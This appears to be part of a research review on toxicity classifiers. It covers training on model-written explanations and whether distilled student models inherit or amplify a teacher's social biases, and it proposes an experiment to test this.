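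Training on this collection improved the larger of the models tested. Llama 2 7B's scores rose 10% to 26% on three datasets it had not been trained on. People also tended to prefer the new explanations. For 31 of 50 posts, most raters chose the explanation from the newly trained Llama 2 7B.

Nghiem and Daumé read only 20 of the training explanations from each of the eight datasets, and changed the prompt until they were satisfied with the style, the consistency with the label and the fit with the definition. None of these criteria concerns differences between groups. They acknowledge that training on such text could pass on a language model's implicit biases, but they didn't measure whether it did. One of their test sets was HateCheck, so a later team could easily compare results across that set's target groups before and after training.

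### Does a student model take over its teacher's bias?

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce a "teacher" model's output. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) treats the transfer of a teacher's errors as a general statistical problem, because the usual training rewards the student for matching the teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

Experiments support this concern, but the evidence on social bias is thin. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) found that students trained on the output of models for images and text inherited their teachers' biases and failure modes, though these biases are not necessarily about social groups. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested teachers that had been trained to avoid relying on spurious correlations, which are features that tend to occur with a label but aren't a reason for it. Ordinary distillation didn't reliably pass on this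 improvement. Many students relied on spurious correlations more than their teachers did, so a student may fail a bias test that its teacher passed.

A student model can exaggerate a bias because it usually picks the more probable label. Suppose a teacher labels as toxic 60% of the harmless posts that contain some dialect feature, and the student can't tell which 60%. The student learns to give such posts a 0.6 probability of being toxic, so it labels all of them toxic. If the teacher had labeled 40% of them toxic, the student would label none. The bias could grow or disappear, and testing only the teacher would not show which.

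A more direct experiment would train two students on the same posts, one with the teacher's labels and the other with independent human labels. The researchers would test both students and the teacher on matched pairs of posts that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention. If the student trained on the teacher's labels showed a gap between paired posts similar to the teacher's, and the other student didn't, the labels would be the likely cause. Both students should start from the same pre-trained model, and the researchers should test that model too, because it may already have learned the same bias from its corpus.
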